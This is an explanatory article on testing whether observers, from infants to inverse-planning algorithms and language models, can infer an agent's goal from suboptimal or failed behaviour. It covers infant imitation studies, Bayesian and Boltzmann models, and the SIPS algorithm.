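# Testing whether AI systems can infer goals from suboptimal and failed behaviour

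## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour that falls short

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. This is fairly easy when the agent goes straight to its goal and reaches it. But people and machines often take detours, slip, act on false beliefs or never succeed, and then the outcome no longer reveals the goal. Psychologists, cognitive scientists and researchers in automated planning have tested whether observers can still infer the goal in these cases. The observers have included infants, adults, algorithms and, more recently, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

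Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people animations of an agent in a maze with three coloured gems. Doors block some of the routes, and each key works only once. In one animation the agent wants the red gem, which lies behind two doors. It has one key and could collect two more, but it uses the key on the first door and gets permanently stuck at the second. Viewers concluded that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they knew it would never reach it.

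### The parts of a test

The agent in the maze is the *demonstrator*, and the recorded sequence of its actions is a *demonstration*. The *observer* is the person, algorithm or language model that has to infer the goal, usually by choosing from a list of *candidate goals* (here, the three gems).

A *suboptimal demonstration* reaches the goal, or still could, but less efficiently than possible. A *failed demonstration* ends without the demonstrator reaching the goal, sometimes because one of its own actions made the goal unreachable. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with an agent that wants a blue gem. In one maze, the agent sets off too early and has to turn back for a key. In the other, it fails because it uses its first key to get closer to the gem when it needed to collect two more keys first.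 Partway through a recording, an observer may be unable to tell which kind of demonstration it is watching.

Researchers describe an environment, such as the maze, by its states, actions and costs. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, which doors are locked and which keys it holds. An action turns one state into another. Each action has a cost, often one unit per step. In that case the lowest-cost plan is the shortest one, and the number of extra steps measures how far a demonstration falls short of it. Many of the tests use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that represents a state as a list of facts and an action as a set of preconditions and effects. For instance, to unlock a door, the agent must hold a key and stand beside the door; afterwards the door is open and the key is gone. A goal is a fact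 that the agent wants to make true, such as having the red gem.

Before seeing any action, the observer gives each candidate goal a probability, the *prior*. With three gems and no other information, that might be one third each. The *likelihood* is how probable the observed actions would be if the demonstrator had a particular goal. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the observer's probability for each goal after seeing the actions. Inferring a goal this way, by modelling how an agent would plan for each goal, is called *inverse planning*.

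Most of the difficulty is in the likelihood, because it depends on how well the observer thinks the demonstrator plans. A perfect planner that wanted the red gem would have fetched the other keys first, so an observer who expects perfect planning has trouble explaining why a demonstrator with that goal would unlock the first door when it did. If the observer instead expects the demonstrator to look only a few moves ahead, unlocking that door is good evidence that it wants the red gem.

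A language model in such a test typically receives text: the rules of the environment, the starting layout, the actions so far, the candidate goals, and a question about which goal is most likely. Some tests are written in formal notation and others as a short story in ordinary English. Models that accept images may get pictures or video. The model answers with one goal or with a probability for each. It is not told that the demonstrator might be making a mistake unless the test's designer includes that information.

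### Failed attempts in infant research

The question predates language models and came out of research on *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and goals to others. In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff reported that a language-trained chimpanzee could pick the picture showing the solution to an actor's problem. Most later work on children relied on asking them questions, which excluded those much younger than two and a half. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, avoided this limit by having toddlers respond with actions instead of words.

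He tested forty 18-month-olds in four groups of ten, using five custom-built objects that no child could have seen before. The first group watched an adult perform a target act with each object, such as pulling a dumbbell apart, pressing a recessed button with a stick or hanging a loop on a prong. The second group saw only failed attempts, in which the adult's hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, the stick came down beside the button or the loop dropped to the table. The adult failed at each act three times, in a different way each time, and showed no sign of failure in face or voice. The third group saw the adult handle the objects for the same length of time without attempting the target acts, and the fourth saw no demonstration. Every child then had 20 seconds with each object.

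Children who had seen only failures produced an average of 4.0 of the five target acts. Those who had seen the acts succeed produced 3.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two control groups produced 1.0 and 1.2. Children in the failure group took only about five seconds on average to produce a target act, and Meltzoff found no sign on the videotapes that they were using trial and error.

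A second experiment, with sixty other 18-month-olds, compared an adult's failed attempts with those of a mechanical device. The device's pincers gripped the dumbbell, pulled outward and slipped off, much as the adult's fingers had. Of the children who watched a person fail, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers interpret the movements of people, but not of things, as aimed at goals. He acknowledged that the children may have understood that the act had a goal without attributing an intention, as a mental state, to the adult.

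Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested whether infants would act on such an inference to help someone else. Twenty-four 18-month-olds each saw an adult perform ten tasks, five in which the adult had a problem and five in which the adult did not, so twelve infants saw each version of a task. In one task, the adult tried to put magazines into a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors. In the control version, the adult also bumped into the doors, but while lifting the magazines onto the top of the cabinet. In another task, the adult dropped a marker and reached for it unsuccessfully, or in the control version threw it on the floor on purpose.

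In six of the ten tasks the infants performed the helpful act significantly more often when the adult had a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. In 84% of the cases the help came within the first ten seconds, before anyone asked and while the adult was still looking only at the object. Three young chimpanzees given similar tasks helped reliably only when a person was reaching for something. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes the goal easier to understand.

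The controls are the best part of this study. A *matched pair* is two scenes that differ in one respect that should change the inferred goal. An infant who just liked opening cabinets would have opened them in both scenes. The four tasks that showed no difference are harder to interpret, because a child may understand what an adult wants and still not help.

### The objects or the intention?

The infants in Meltzoff's study may have learned what the objects can do without inferring what the adult meant to do. It is fairly easy to see from the shapes of a loop and a prong how they fit together, and a failed attempt makes this easier by bringing them together. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, pointed out that the original control for handling the objects did not rule this out. In the failed attempts, the beads touched the rim of the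 cylinder before falling outside it, whereas in the control they fell onto the table without touching the cylinder.

To test this, Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure and added two conditions. In the first, infants saw each object in its starting and finished states, while a screen hid the adult's actions. In the second, the adult held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and then put them back, without completing the act or visibly failing at it. The dumbbell had no separate parts to bring together, so the adult just held it still. The table gives the average share of objects on which infants produced the target act within 20 seconds.

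| What the infants saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Start and end states only | – | 48% | 39% |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48% |
| Unrelated handling | 20% | 25% | – |
| No demonstration | 24% | – | – |

Failed attempts did not produce significantly more target acts than the added conditions did in either of the newer experiments, though in the first they produced significantly more than unrelated handling. The gap between failed attempts and successful demonstrations widened when Huang and colleagues counted only the first thing each infant did with an object. Among the 19-month-olds, 60% of first actions after a successful demonstration were the target act, compared with 32% after failed attempts. If the infants had inferred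 the intention directly from the failure, one would expect them to carry it out at once, but they seem to have explored first.

This is a real problem for the original interpretation, but a smaller one than it looks. With ten infants per group, 54% against 48% is weak evidence that the two conditions are equivalent, and in the first experiment the group that saw only start and end states also did not differ significantly from the unrelated-handling group. The infants who saw failed attempts did much worse than those in Meltzoff's study. Huang and colleagues suggest that their stricter scoring, which put near misses in a separate category, may explain part of this, and they acknowledge that they may have run the procedure somewhat differently. The first-action measure is also limited because a child who has only seen failures may know what the adult wanted but still need a moment to find out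 how to do it.

If the movement of the objects were enough, the machine's slipping pincers should have worked nearly as well as slipping fingers, but they did not. That experiment used only the dumbbell, the one object of the five whose target act is to take something apart, so it doesn't show whether the same is true for loops and beads.

A further objection is that the new conditions may also reveal an intention. Someone who sees beads on the table, then a screen, then beads in a cylinder can guess that the person behind the screen wanted them there. *Preschoolers' behavioural reenactment of "failed attempts"* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2006) could not exclude this. That follow-up tested children of 31 and 41 months, who by other measures can already read intentions, and found the same pattern: the children were no more likely to produce the target act as their first action after seeing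 a failed attempt than after seeing the start and end states. So the pattern cannot show that a child is unable to read intentions, because the procedure is poor at detecting whether the child is doing so. The paper ends with a mixed view, in which reading intentions, learning about objects and simply copying movements all shape what a child does.

Tests that do not require infants to handle anything avoid part of the problem. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, 10- and 12-month-olds treated failed reaches as directed at a goal, as judged by how long they looked at later events. Tests with adults can remove the wanted object from the scene altogether. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) showed people a student who walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner of a building, sees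 a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. They judged that he most wanted Mexican food, although no Mexican truck was there. A rule such as "people want what they move towards" cannot produce that answer, because it requires some idea of what the student believed he might find.

Almost the same dispute arises when the observer is a language model instead of an infant. A *surface cue* is a feature of a test item that lets the observer find the right answer without reasoning about the agent's goal. The shape of the loop and prong may have been one for the infants.

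### Why the ability matters

To help someone, an assistant has to know what they are trying to do and what stands in the way. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2024) gives the example of a toddler who opens a closet for his father, whose arms are full of presents. To help in the same way, an AI system would have to infer that the father wants to put the presents in the closet, that he would drop some of them if he freed a hand, and that his plan will fail unless someone else opens the door. Help is most useful before the plan fails, when the assistant cannot yet learn anything from the outcome.

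Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function, a numerical description of what an agent values, from the agent's behaviour. They have mostly assumed that people act optimally or with simple random noise. In *Building machines that better understand human goals*, an article from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, the researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan warns that AI systems might treat our failure to reach a goal as evidence that we never wanted it. Her example is social media, where algorithms that learn from unplanned, reflexive use have led people towards dependency and polarisation. A system that learns preferences this way will infer that people wanted the results of their mistakes, and will then help them get more of those results.

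This error also occurs on a small scale in the maze. In addition to testing human observers, Alanqary and colleagues ran a standard model that assumes the agent knows the value of every action and usually chooses a good one. When the agent spent its key on the first door, the model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem still within reach, so a helper relying on the model would fetch the wrong gem.

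A system can just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat a deliberate outcome as a failure. If someone throws a marker on the floor on purpose, for example, a system that assumes every bad outcome was unintended will keep handing it back.

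## Producing demonstrations that go wrong

To test whether an observer makes either of these errors, a designer needs recordings of flawed behaviour and must know what the demonstrator wanted in each one. The outcome of a failed demonstration does not reveal this, so designers choose the goal first. They then have a computer program, a person or a language model pursue it imperfectly, or they draw the flawed path themselves.

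### A program that makes mistakes

Alanqary and colleagues describe a program in which an agent can go wrong in its goal, its plan or its actions. It extends an earlier program by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which only the planning is imperfect.

The program first draws an original goal from the candidate goals, which is the right answer and stays fixed for the whole run. The program also keeps a current goal, which the agent is working towards. At every step, with a small fixed probability, the current goal may switch between the original and a corrupted copy of it. At a probability of 0.2, a corrupted goal lasts five steps on average. In the block-stacking environment, where the agent builds a tower of lettered blocks that spells a word, the corrupted copy is a random rearrangement of the letters, so an agent that wants "pear" may start building "paer". Alanqary and colleagues left this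 kind of mistake out of the maze, where the goals are too simple to confuse.

The agent then follows its existing plan if that plan has an action for its current state. If the plan has run out or does not cover that state, the agent makes a new plan from there. Confusion about the goal therefore affects behaviour only if the agent makes a new plan while confused, and an agent that has recovered still finishes the plan it made before recovering.

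Each time the agent plans, it has a limited search budget, which is the number of states it may examine before it has to act. The program draws this budget from a negative binomial distribution. One can picture an agent that loses patience with probability 1 − *q* after each state it examines, and stops searching once it has lost patience *r* times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated their data with *r* = 2 and *q* = 0.95, which gives an average budget of *rq*/(1 − *q*) = 38 states. The most likely budgets are 18 and 19. About 3% are above 100, and about 4% are five or fewer, so the agent occasionally acts after almost no search.

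The agent uses its budget to run a noisy version of A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each state it could examine next, A\* estimates the total cost of reaching the goal through that state, *f* = *c* + *h*, where *c* is the cost of getting to the state and *h*, the heuristic, is a quick estimate of the remaining cost. Ordinary A\* always examines the state with the lowest *f*, but the noisy version chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−*f*/γ), so a higher γ means more noise. If two states have estimated totals of 10 and 11 steps, the agent examines the better one first 88% of the time at γ = 0.5 and almost always at γ = 0.1. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the route to the last state it examined and then plans again.

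Finally, the agent usually takes the planned action, but with a small probability it slips and takes another available action at random. At a probability of 0.05, a demonstration of 20 actions contains one slip on average. A slip usually puts the agent in a state that its plan did not cover, so it replans at once and can often correct the error within a few steps.

### What the mistakes look like

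A slip shows up as a wrong action, such as walking one square too far or picking up the block next to the intended one. An agent with a confused goal behaves in a more orderly way, competently building the wrong tower and later taking it apart.

Planning mistakes depend on the heuristic as well as the budget. In the maze, *h* is the walking distance to the gem as if every door were open, so the search favours states close to the gem. If the budget runs out before the search reveals that the second door needs another key, the agent plans to use its only key on the first door. In block stacking, the heuristic doesn't account for a block becoming inaccessible once another sits on top of it, so the agent sometimes buries a letter that it will need.

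Both mistakes come from a plan that was cut short, but the agent can uncover a buried block and cannot recover a used key. Such a plan leads to backtracking where actions can be undone, and may lead to irreversible failure where they cannot. Whether a set of demonstrations contains failures therefore depends on the environment as much as on the demonstrator, and most of the environments that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used do not allow irreversible failure.

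An observer can't always tell from behaviour which kind of mistake an agent made. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves the house without their keys. If the person turns back after one step, it may have been a slip, but if they get as far as the bus stop, they probably failed to plan. The planning mistakes in Alanqary and colleagues' block-stacking recordings took only one or two actions to undo. The researchers suspect this is why a model that did not include planning mistakes still matched people's judgments of these recordings well.

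Alanqary and colleagues had a program that could generate mistakes, but they used it to model the observer and designed all 32 of their animations by hand, 16 for each environment. They chose the program's settings to match what human viewers inferred. The best-fitting slip probability of 0.05 is therefore at most an estimate of how error-prone people expect others to be, not of how often people actually slip.

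Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did sample demonstrations from their program. They used γ = 0.1, which does little more than break ties when costs and distances are whole numbers, so the errors must have come almost entirely from short budgets and misleading heuristics. They also found that a demonstrator can be too bad to be useful. When they gave the block-stacking agent a heuristic that only counts the missing parts of the goal, its behaviour became close to random. Even though their inference method assumed the correct heuristic, it ranked the right word first in only 37% of cases after seeing three quarters of the actions, compared with 20% for guessing among the five words.

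### Other ways to obtain flawed behaviour

Researchers in automated planning often use a simpler method. In *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) generated suboptimal plans with weighted A\*, which multiplies the heuristic by a constant, in their case 2. This gives more weight to how close a state looks to the goal than to the length of the route to it, so the search returns a longer route. The average plan grew from 10.2 to 15.8 actions in their grid environment and from 10.5 to 12.5 in their satellite-scheduling environment.

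Meneguzzi and colleagues describe this use of weighted A\* as a way to emulate bounded rationality, but the resemblance is limited. The algorithm plans the whole route before the agent moves and returns only routes that reach the goal, so it never produces a failure. It also leaves out steps that merely undo the previous one, because returning to an earlier state only lengthens the route. The resulting demonstrations therefore contain roundabout routes, but not the false starts and corrections that often reveal what a person is trying to do.

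Another option is to build in a particular bias. The most common choice is a *Boltzmann-rational agent*, the kind that the standard model in the maze study assumed. It picks better actions with exponentially higher probability. Its errors are scattered and local, because it never misjudges what an action leads to. A short-sighted agent makes more systematic errors. In earlier work that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, such agents gave no weight to rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. This works poorly when the only reward is a gem twenty steps away, because an agent that looks five steps ahead has no reason to prefer one direction to another. The bounded planner avoids this because its heuristic guides it towards promising intermediate states. Alanqary and colleagues list further biases that their own program lacks, including preferences that change over time and wrong beliefs about how the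 environment works.

Designing demonstrations by hand gives the most control. Alanqary and colleagues could make sure that each kind of mistake appeared and shape each path so that one explanation was more plausible than the others. The drawback is that the "true" goal is whatever the designer had in mind, not a goal that any agent had. Designers also tend to draw mistakes that they expect viewers to understand.

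People make more natural mistakes, and a designer can tell them what to aim for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited five volunteers at MIT and gave each of them 15 maze tasks and 15 block-stacking tasks, with the goal described in words. The volunteers chose every action by pressing a key. They could stop if the goal became unreachable, but the procedure recorded their actions only if they reached it. The data therefore include human detours but not human failures, which would have been the most valuable for this kind of test. A designer could easily fix this by keeping the abandoned runs.

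### Language models as demonstrators

A designer can also use a language model as the demonstrator and state its goals in the prompt. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The prompts described 24 personas. Some cared only about their own earnings, and others about a partner's earnings, inequality, the environment or a mixture of these. Each model played three shared-resource games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it was given.

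The difficulty is that a choice reflects both what the agent wants and how well it plans. A low contribution to a common fund could mean that the agent cares little about its partner, looks only at the current round or gives little weight to later ones. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the preferences together with five features of decision-making:

- how consistently the agent picks the actions it values most
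- how much it discounts later rounds
- how often it considers only the current round
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action
- how often it chooses at random

The inferred preferences broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games, but the match was sometimes poor. For a persona meant to care only about the environment, the inferred weight on the environment should have been 1. It averaged 0.99 in a game about preventing a collective loss, 0.88 in one about contributing to a public good and only 0.42 in one about harvesting a shared resource. The instruction may have influenced choices less in the harvesting game, the game may be bad at separating one preference from another, or the assumed model of decision-making may be wrong. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating everything jointly does not guarantee a unique separation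 of preferences from decision-making.

There is some evidence that the departures are real. The estimated preferences predicted choices in new scenarios better than the instructed ones did, even when Abels and colleagues refitted the features of decision-making around the instructed preferences. This is a problem for tests that treat the prompted goal as the correct answer. The bounded planner uses its goal to calculate every plan, whereas a language model may act on something other than its instructions. The games also have no end state to reach or miss, so it remains unclear how faithfully a model would pursue a single assigned goal, such as the red gem.

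### Flawed behaviour and flawed records

The flaws described so far are in the agent's behaviour, which was suboptimal or failed. The record of its actions can also be flawed, and the planning literature sometimes uses "noise" for both kinds of flaw. *Missing observations* are actions that the agent took but the observer does not see, and *false observations* are recorded actions that the agent never took.

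Flawed behaviour is easy to confuse with a flawed record of behaviour. A poor planner looks efficient if the record omits its detour. A recorded action that the agent never took can look like a detour. A recording that stops early may seem to show a failure when the agent went on to succeed.

An example from Meneguzzi and colleagues' 2024 paper shows why the difference matters. An agent on a grid can go to either of two goals, each three steps away, and takes seven steps to reach the first. The shortest plan that includes all seven observed actions takes 7 steps for the first goal and 9 for the second, which is 4 and 6 more than necessary. A method that picks the goal with the smaller excess is therefore right despite the detour. Adding one false action to the record raises the plan lengths to 13 and 11 and the excesses to 10 and 8, so the method picks the wrong goal. It picks the right goal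 again if it may ignore up to a fifth of the record, but it could then also ignore an informative real action.

Designers create records with missing or false observations by editing a recording afterwards. For missing observations, Meneguzzi and colleagues kept a random 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the actions in their original order. For false ones, they inserted random actions equal to 20% of the record, rounded up. An earlier dataset, from Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues' *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2020), was harsher because every record had at least two false actions, however short it was. In one environment, the records that showed a quarter of the plan had 4.4 actions on average, so nearly half of the actions the observer saw had never happened.

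Since a designer can edit any recording in this way, the sources of demonstrations differ only in the behaviour they provide.

| Source | Suboptimal agent | Failed agent | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded planner | Yes | Yes, if the environment allows it | Drawn before the run |
| Weighted A\* | Yes | No | Given to the search |
| Boltzmann-rational agent | Yes | Only by chance | Built into the agent's values |
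| Hand-designed path | Yes | Yes | The designer's intention |
| Human player | Yes | Yes, if the designer keeps failed runs | Instruction |
| Language model in the shared-resource games | Yes | No end state to miss | Instruction, which it may not follow |

### Which goal counts as the true one

Alanqary and colleagues ask the observer for the agent's original goal, not its current one. For the agent that spells "paer", the right answer is "pear" throughout, even while the agent is trying to build something else. This is reasonable for a brief confusion, but it does not cover a real change of mind. After building "paer", an agent might decide that it wants "reap", which takes fewer moves from there than "pear". Up to that point, the recording is identical to one of an agent that has misspelled "pear". No single label fits the whole demonstration, so the designer has to record the goal at each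 step and ask the observer for the current goal.

Giving up raises a similar problem. When a player who was told to get the red gem locks it out of reach and stops, the correct goal label for the whole recording is still the red gem. If they then fetch the yellow gem instead, their goal has changed, and a designer who labels the whole recording by its outcome will mislabel the earlier actions.

Labelling by outcome also fails when an agent succeeds by accident. A slip might complete a word the agent was not trying to spell, and the tower would then match a candidate goal the agent never had. If the slip completes the word the agent wanted, the label is correct, but the last action is poor evidence of that goal.

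Even if the designer knows the goal for certain, it may be impossible to infer from the record. Meneguzzi and colleagues therefore accept more than one answer. For each candidate goal, they divide the cost of the lowest-cost plan that fits the record by the cost of the lowest-cost plan overall. They accept the goal if this ratio is no higher than the demonstrator's own ratio of actual to minimum cost. In their block-stacking problems with suboptimal plans, they accepted an average of 7.3 out of 20 candidate goals when the record showed 10% of the actions, and 1.2 when it showed all of them. Accepting several goals is fairer to the observer than insisting on one, but this method requires the cost of the demonstrator's completed plan, which does not exist if the demonstrator failed.

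## Computing what an observer should conclude

A test designer who knows the demonstrator's goal still needs to know how much the recording reveals about it. If the demonstrator has only taken two steps down a corridor that leads to every gem, a good observer is undecided, and one that confidently names the right gem has guessed. Inverse planning gives a reference answer for each moment of the recording. No observer can do better on average if the method's prior and its model of the demonstrator are correct, so it is a natural standard for judging people and language models. However, it can assign high confidence to the wrong goal when the model of the demonstrator is wrong.

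### The posterior and the Boltzmann policy

Suppose the observer has seen actions *a*₁ to *a*ₜ, taken in states *s*₁ to *s*ₜ. For each candidate goal *g*, Bayes' rule gives

P(*g* | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *g*) × … × P(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *g*)

The sign ∝ means that the observer computes the right-hand side for every goal, then divides each result by their total so the probabilities add up to one. This is mostly simple arithmetic when the list of goals is short. The algorithm in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) gives each goal a starting weight based on its prior, then multiplies that weight by the probability of each new action.

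The formula leaves open where the action probabilities come from. The usual choice is the Boltzmann policy:

P(*a* | *s*, *g*) = exp(α*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*)) / Σ exp(α*Q*(*s*, *a*′, *g*))

The sum runs over all actions *a*′ available in that state. *Q* is the value of taking an action and then acting as well as possible. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which makes such inferences from descriptions in words, sets *Q* to minus the cost of the lowest-cost plan that begins with the action.

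The noise parameter α controls how reliably the agent picks the better action. When α is zero, the agent picks every action equally often, and as α grows, it approaches a perfect planner. If one of two actions leads to the goal a step sooner, the agent takes it 73% of the time at α = 1 and 99% of the time at α = 5. The parameter therefore also controls how much an observer learns from each action. When α is low, both detours and direct steps are weak evidence about the agent's goal.

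Economists justify the same formula differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists usually assume the agent always picks the best action given its preferences, some of which are passing and hidden from the observer. If those hidden preferences follow a particular probability distribution, the agent's choices look random to the observer and match the Boltzmann formula exactly. The formula therefore fits both an agent that often makes mistakes and one that never does. Which explanation is right hardly matters for predicting what people will do, but it matters for helping them, because a detour could be a mistake to prevent or something they felt like doing.

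### One action, two conclusions

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A red gem lies behind two locked doors, so it takes two keys to reach it. A yellow gem lies in the open. The agent holds one key, which it could use to open a storeroom with two more keys inside. Instead it uses the key on the first door to the red gem, and now it can never open the second. Before this action, the observer considered both gems equally likely to be the agent's goal.

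| Model of the demonstrator | Probability of the action if the goal is red | Probability of the action if the goal is yellow | Posterior for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational agent | 0.001 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Bounded planner | 0.30 | 0.01 | 97% |

In the Boltzmann model, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 for red and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for yellow, so the probability of red is 0.0005 divided by the total, or about 2%. Only the ratio between the two likelihoods affects the result. The action is 50 times as probable under yellow as under red in the Boltzmann model, and 30 times as probable under red as under yellow in the bounded model.

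The Boltzmann model goes wrong because it assumes that the agent knows the value of every action. An agent that wanted the red gem would know that opening this door puts the gem permanently out of reach, which makes it about the worst action available. For an agent that wanted the yellow gem, opening the door only wastes a few steps. Under the model, the action is therefore more likely to be a small mistake by an agent that wanted yellow. A bounded planner that wants red can easily open the door by mistake, because its heuristic ignores doors and its search may end too soon. If it wants yellow, the heuristic gives it no reason to go to the door.

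This also happens with numbers other than those chosen here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a Boltzmann observer on their recording of an agent that wants a blue gem and wastes its key. Early on, the observer assigned increasing probability to the red gem, because that gem was closer and the method discounts distant rewards. Red was still the most probable goal when the agent used its key. By then the agent could reach no gem, so every action had the same value whatever the goal, and the posterior stopped changing.

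They also tested an observer based on *plan recognition as planning*, an approach from automated planning. For each goal, the observer compares the shortest plan that includes the observed actions with the shortest plan overall. The larger the difference, the less probable the goal, with the probability falling exponentially. This method assumes that some plan can still achieve the goal. After the agent wasted its key, the observer went back to giving each gem a probability of one third, even though it had earlier ruled out the red one. In a second failed demonstration, it chose the yellow gem, which was the only one the agent could still get.

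An observer can infer the demonstrator's goal and its flaw from the same action, without committing to one model of the demonstrator. If the observer considers the two models in the example equally likely beforehand, the posterior is 83% for red and 86% for the bounded planner. Red remains the most probable goal as long as the bounded planner has a prior probability of at least about 15%.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

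The calculation is harder for a bounded planner because each action depends on a plan the observer cannot see. An exact calculation would add up the probabilities of every partial plan the agent might have made at every step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), that keeps a set of weighted hypotheses, or *particles*, each consisting of a goal and a plan the agent may be following.

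1. The algorithm samples a goal for each particle from the prior. All particles start with the same weight and an empty plan. In the main experiments there are ten particles per candidate goal, so 50 for the five words in block stacking.
2. At each time step, it extends every particle by simulating what the agent would do next. The simulated agent is a bounded planner, so it searches only when its plan does not cover the current state. Particles with the same goal may draw different search budgets and end up with different plans.
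3. It reweights each particle by how well the simulated state matches the observed one. The match need not be perfect, because the algorithm assumes small errors in recorded positions and a 5% chance that any recorded fact is wrong. Still, being one square off reduces a particle's weight by a factor of about 3,000.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it resamples. It draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which duplicates the good hypotheses and removes most of the poor ones.
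5. Resampling can eliminate a goal that later turns out to be right, so an optional step rejuvenates the particles. The algorithm may propose a new goal that looks close to the agent's current position, or go back to about where a particle's path departed from the observed one and plan again from there. A standard acceptance rule decides which proposals to keep, so that the particles still approximate the posterior.

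The posterior probability of a goal is its particles' share of the total weight. Most of the reduction in computation comes from the second step, because SIPS searches only when one of its hypothetical plans runs out. A Boltzmann observer needs the value of every relevant action for every goal before it can interpret the first move.

In the recording where the agent wastes its key, SIPS had not yet inferred which gem was the goal when the agent picked the key up. It ruled out the red gem when the agent walked past that gem's door, and identified the blue gem as the goal when the agent turned towards the first of the blue gem's doors. The agent's failure did not change this inference.

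### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a Boltzmann policy for each goal and applies Bayes' rule. This second method finds the values by *value iteration*, updating its estimate for one state after another until the estimates settle. The maze has about 100,000 states and a computer-security environment has about 10³⁰, so the method can only update a sample of the states.

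They ran two versions of this baseline. The ordinary version samples states at random, while the other is given the test recordings in advance and updates only the states that appear in them. The second version couldn't be used to observe an agent live, but it shows what the Boltzmann model can do when computation is not a constraint. The table gives the share of recordings in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and the average time per step.

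| Environment | SIPS | Baseline | Baseline with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Maze (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block stacking (5 goals) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Computer security (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

SIPS was much more accurate than the ordinary baseline in three of the four environments, and much faster. In the maze and security environments, the baseline did no better than guessing. Its poor results came more from the computation than from the Boltzmann model. In the taxi environment, which has only 125 states, value iteration converged and the ordinary baseline beat SIPS. With advance access, the baseline ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four environments.

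SIPS did have an advantage early in the recordings. After a quarter of the actions, it ranked the right gem first in 74% of the maze recordings, compared with 44% for the baseline with advance access. It also assigned the true goal a higher probability in every environment except the taxi one. After three quarters of the actions in block stacking, for example, that probability averaged 0.90 for SIPS and 0.45 for the baseline.

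Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to where their model puts the randomness. If agents plan with some randomness and then stick to their plans, an observer can infer a lot about the goal from a few actions. The baseline's settings probably contributed too. The baseline gave a reward only at the goal and discounted it by 10% per step. If that reward is 1, reaching the goal on the tenth step is worth 0.39, and reaching it on the twelfth is worth 0.31. At the noise setting they used, α = 1, an agent choosing between these would take the better option only 52% of the time. Each action therefore barely changes the posterior, even if the right goal is slightly more probable than the others. For their comparison with human judgments, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raised α to 5 because the resulting probabilities were more like people's.

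The run times are also not strictly comparable, since SIPS ran in Julia and the baseline in Python on a different processor. The number of states each method visited is a better measure. In the maze, SIPS visited about 2,100 states and the ordinary baseline 250,000.

Plan recognition as planning was generally the most accurate method, though it needed up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS. On suboptimal maze recordings, it ranked the right gem first in 83% of cases after three quarters of the actions, compared with 70% for SIPS. On suboptimal block-stacking recordings, it was right in every case, even after only a quarter of the actions, when SIPS was right in 80%.

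This is surprising, because those recordings came from the program that SIPS is designed to invert. On average, an exact posterior under the correct model would rank the true goal first at least as often as any other method. Unless the difference is due to chance, SIPS must have lost accuracy through its approximations, which used only ten particles per goal. Anyone who uses it as the standard for other observers should therefore check that adding particles does not change its answers. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) avoids part of this problem by assigning one particle to every combination of goal and belief, instead of sampling them.

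The accuracy figures also provide very little evidence about failed demonstrations, because few of the environments allow irreversible failure and the accuracy runs left out the rejuvenation step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this step is needed to handle highly suboptimal and failed plans, but that it is hard to tune and can slow the algorithm down. The evidence that SIPS handles failure comes from a few maze recordings designed to test this. On those recordings, they used rejuvenation and 30 particles per goal, and found that the algorithm's answers resembled people's.

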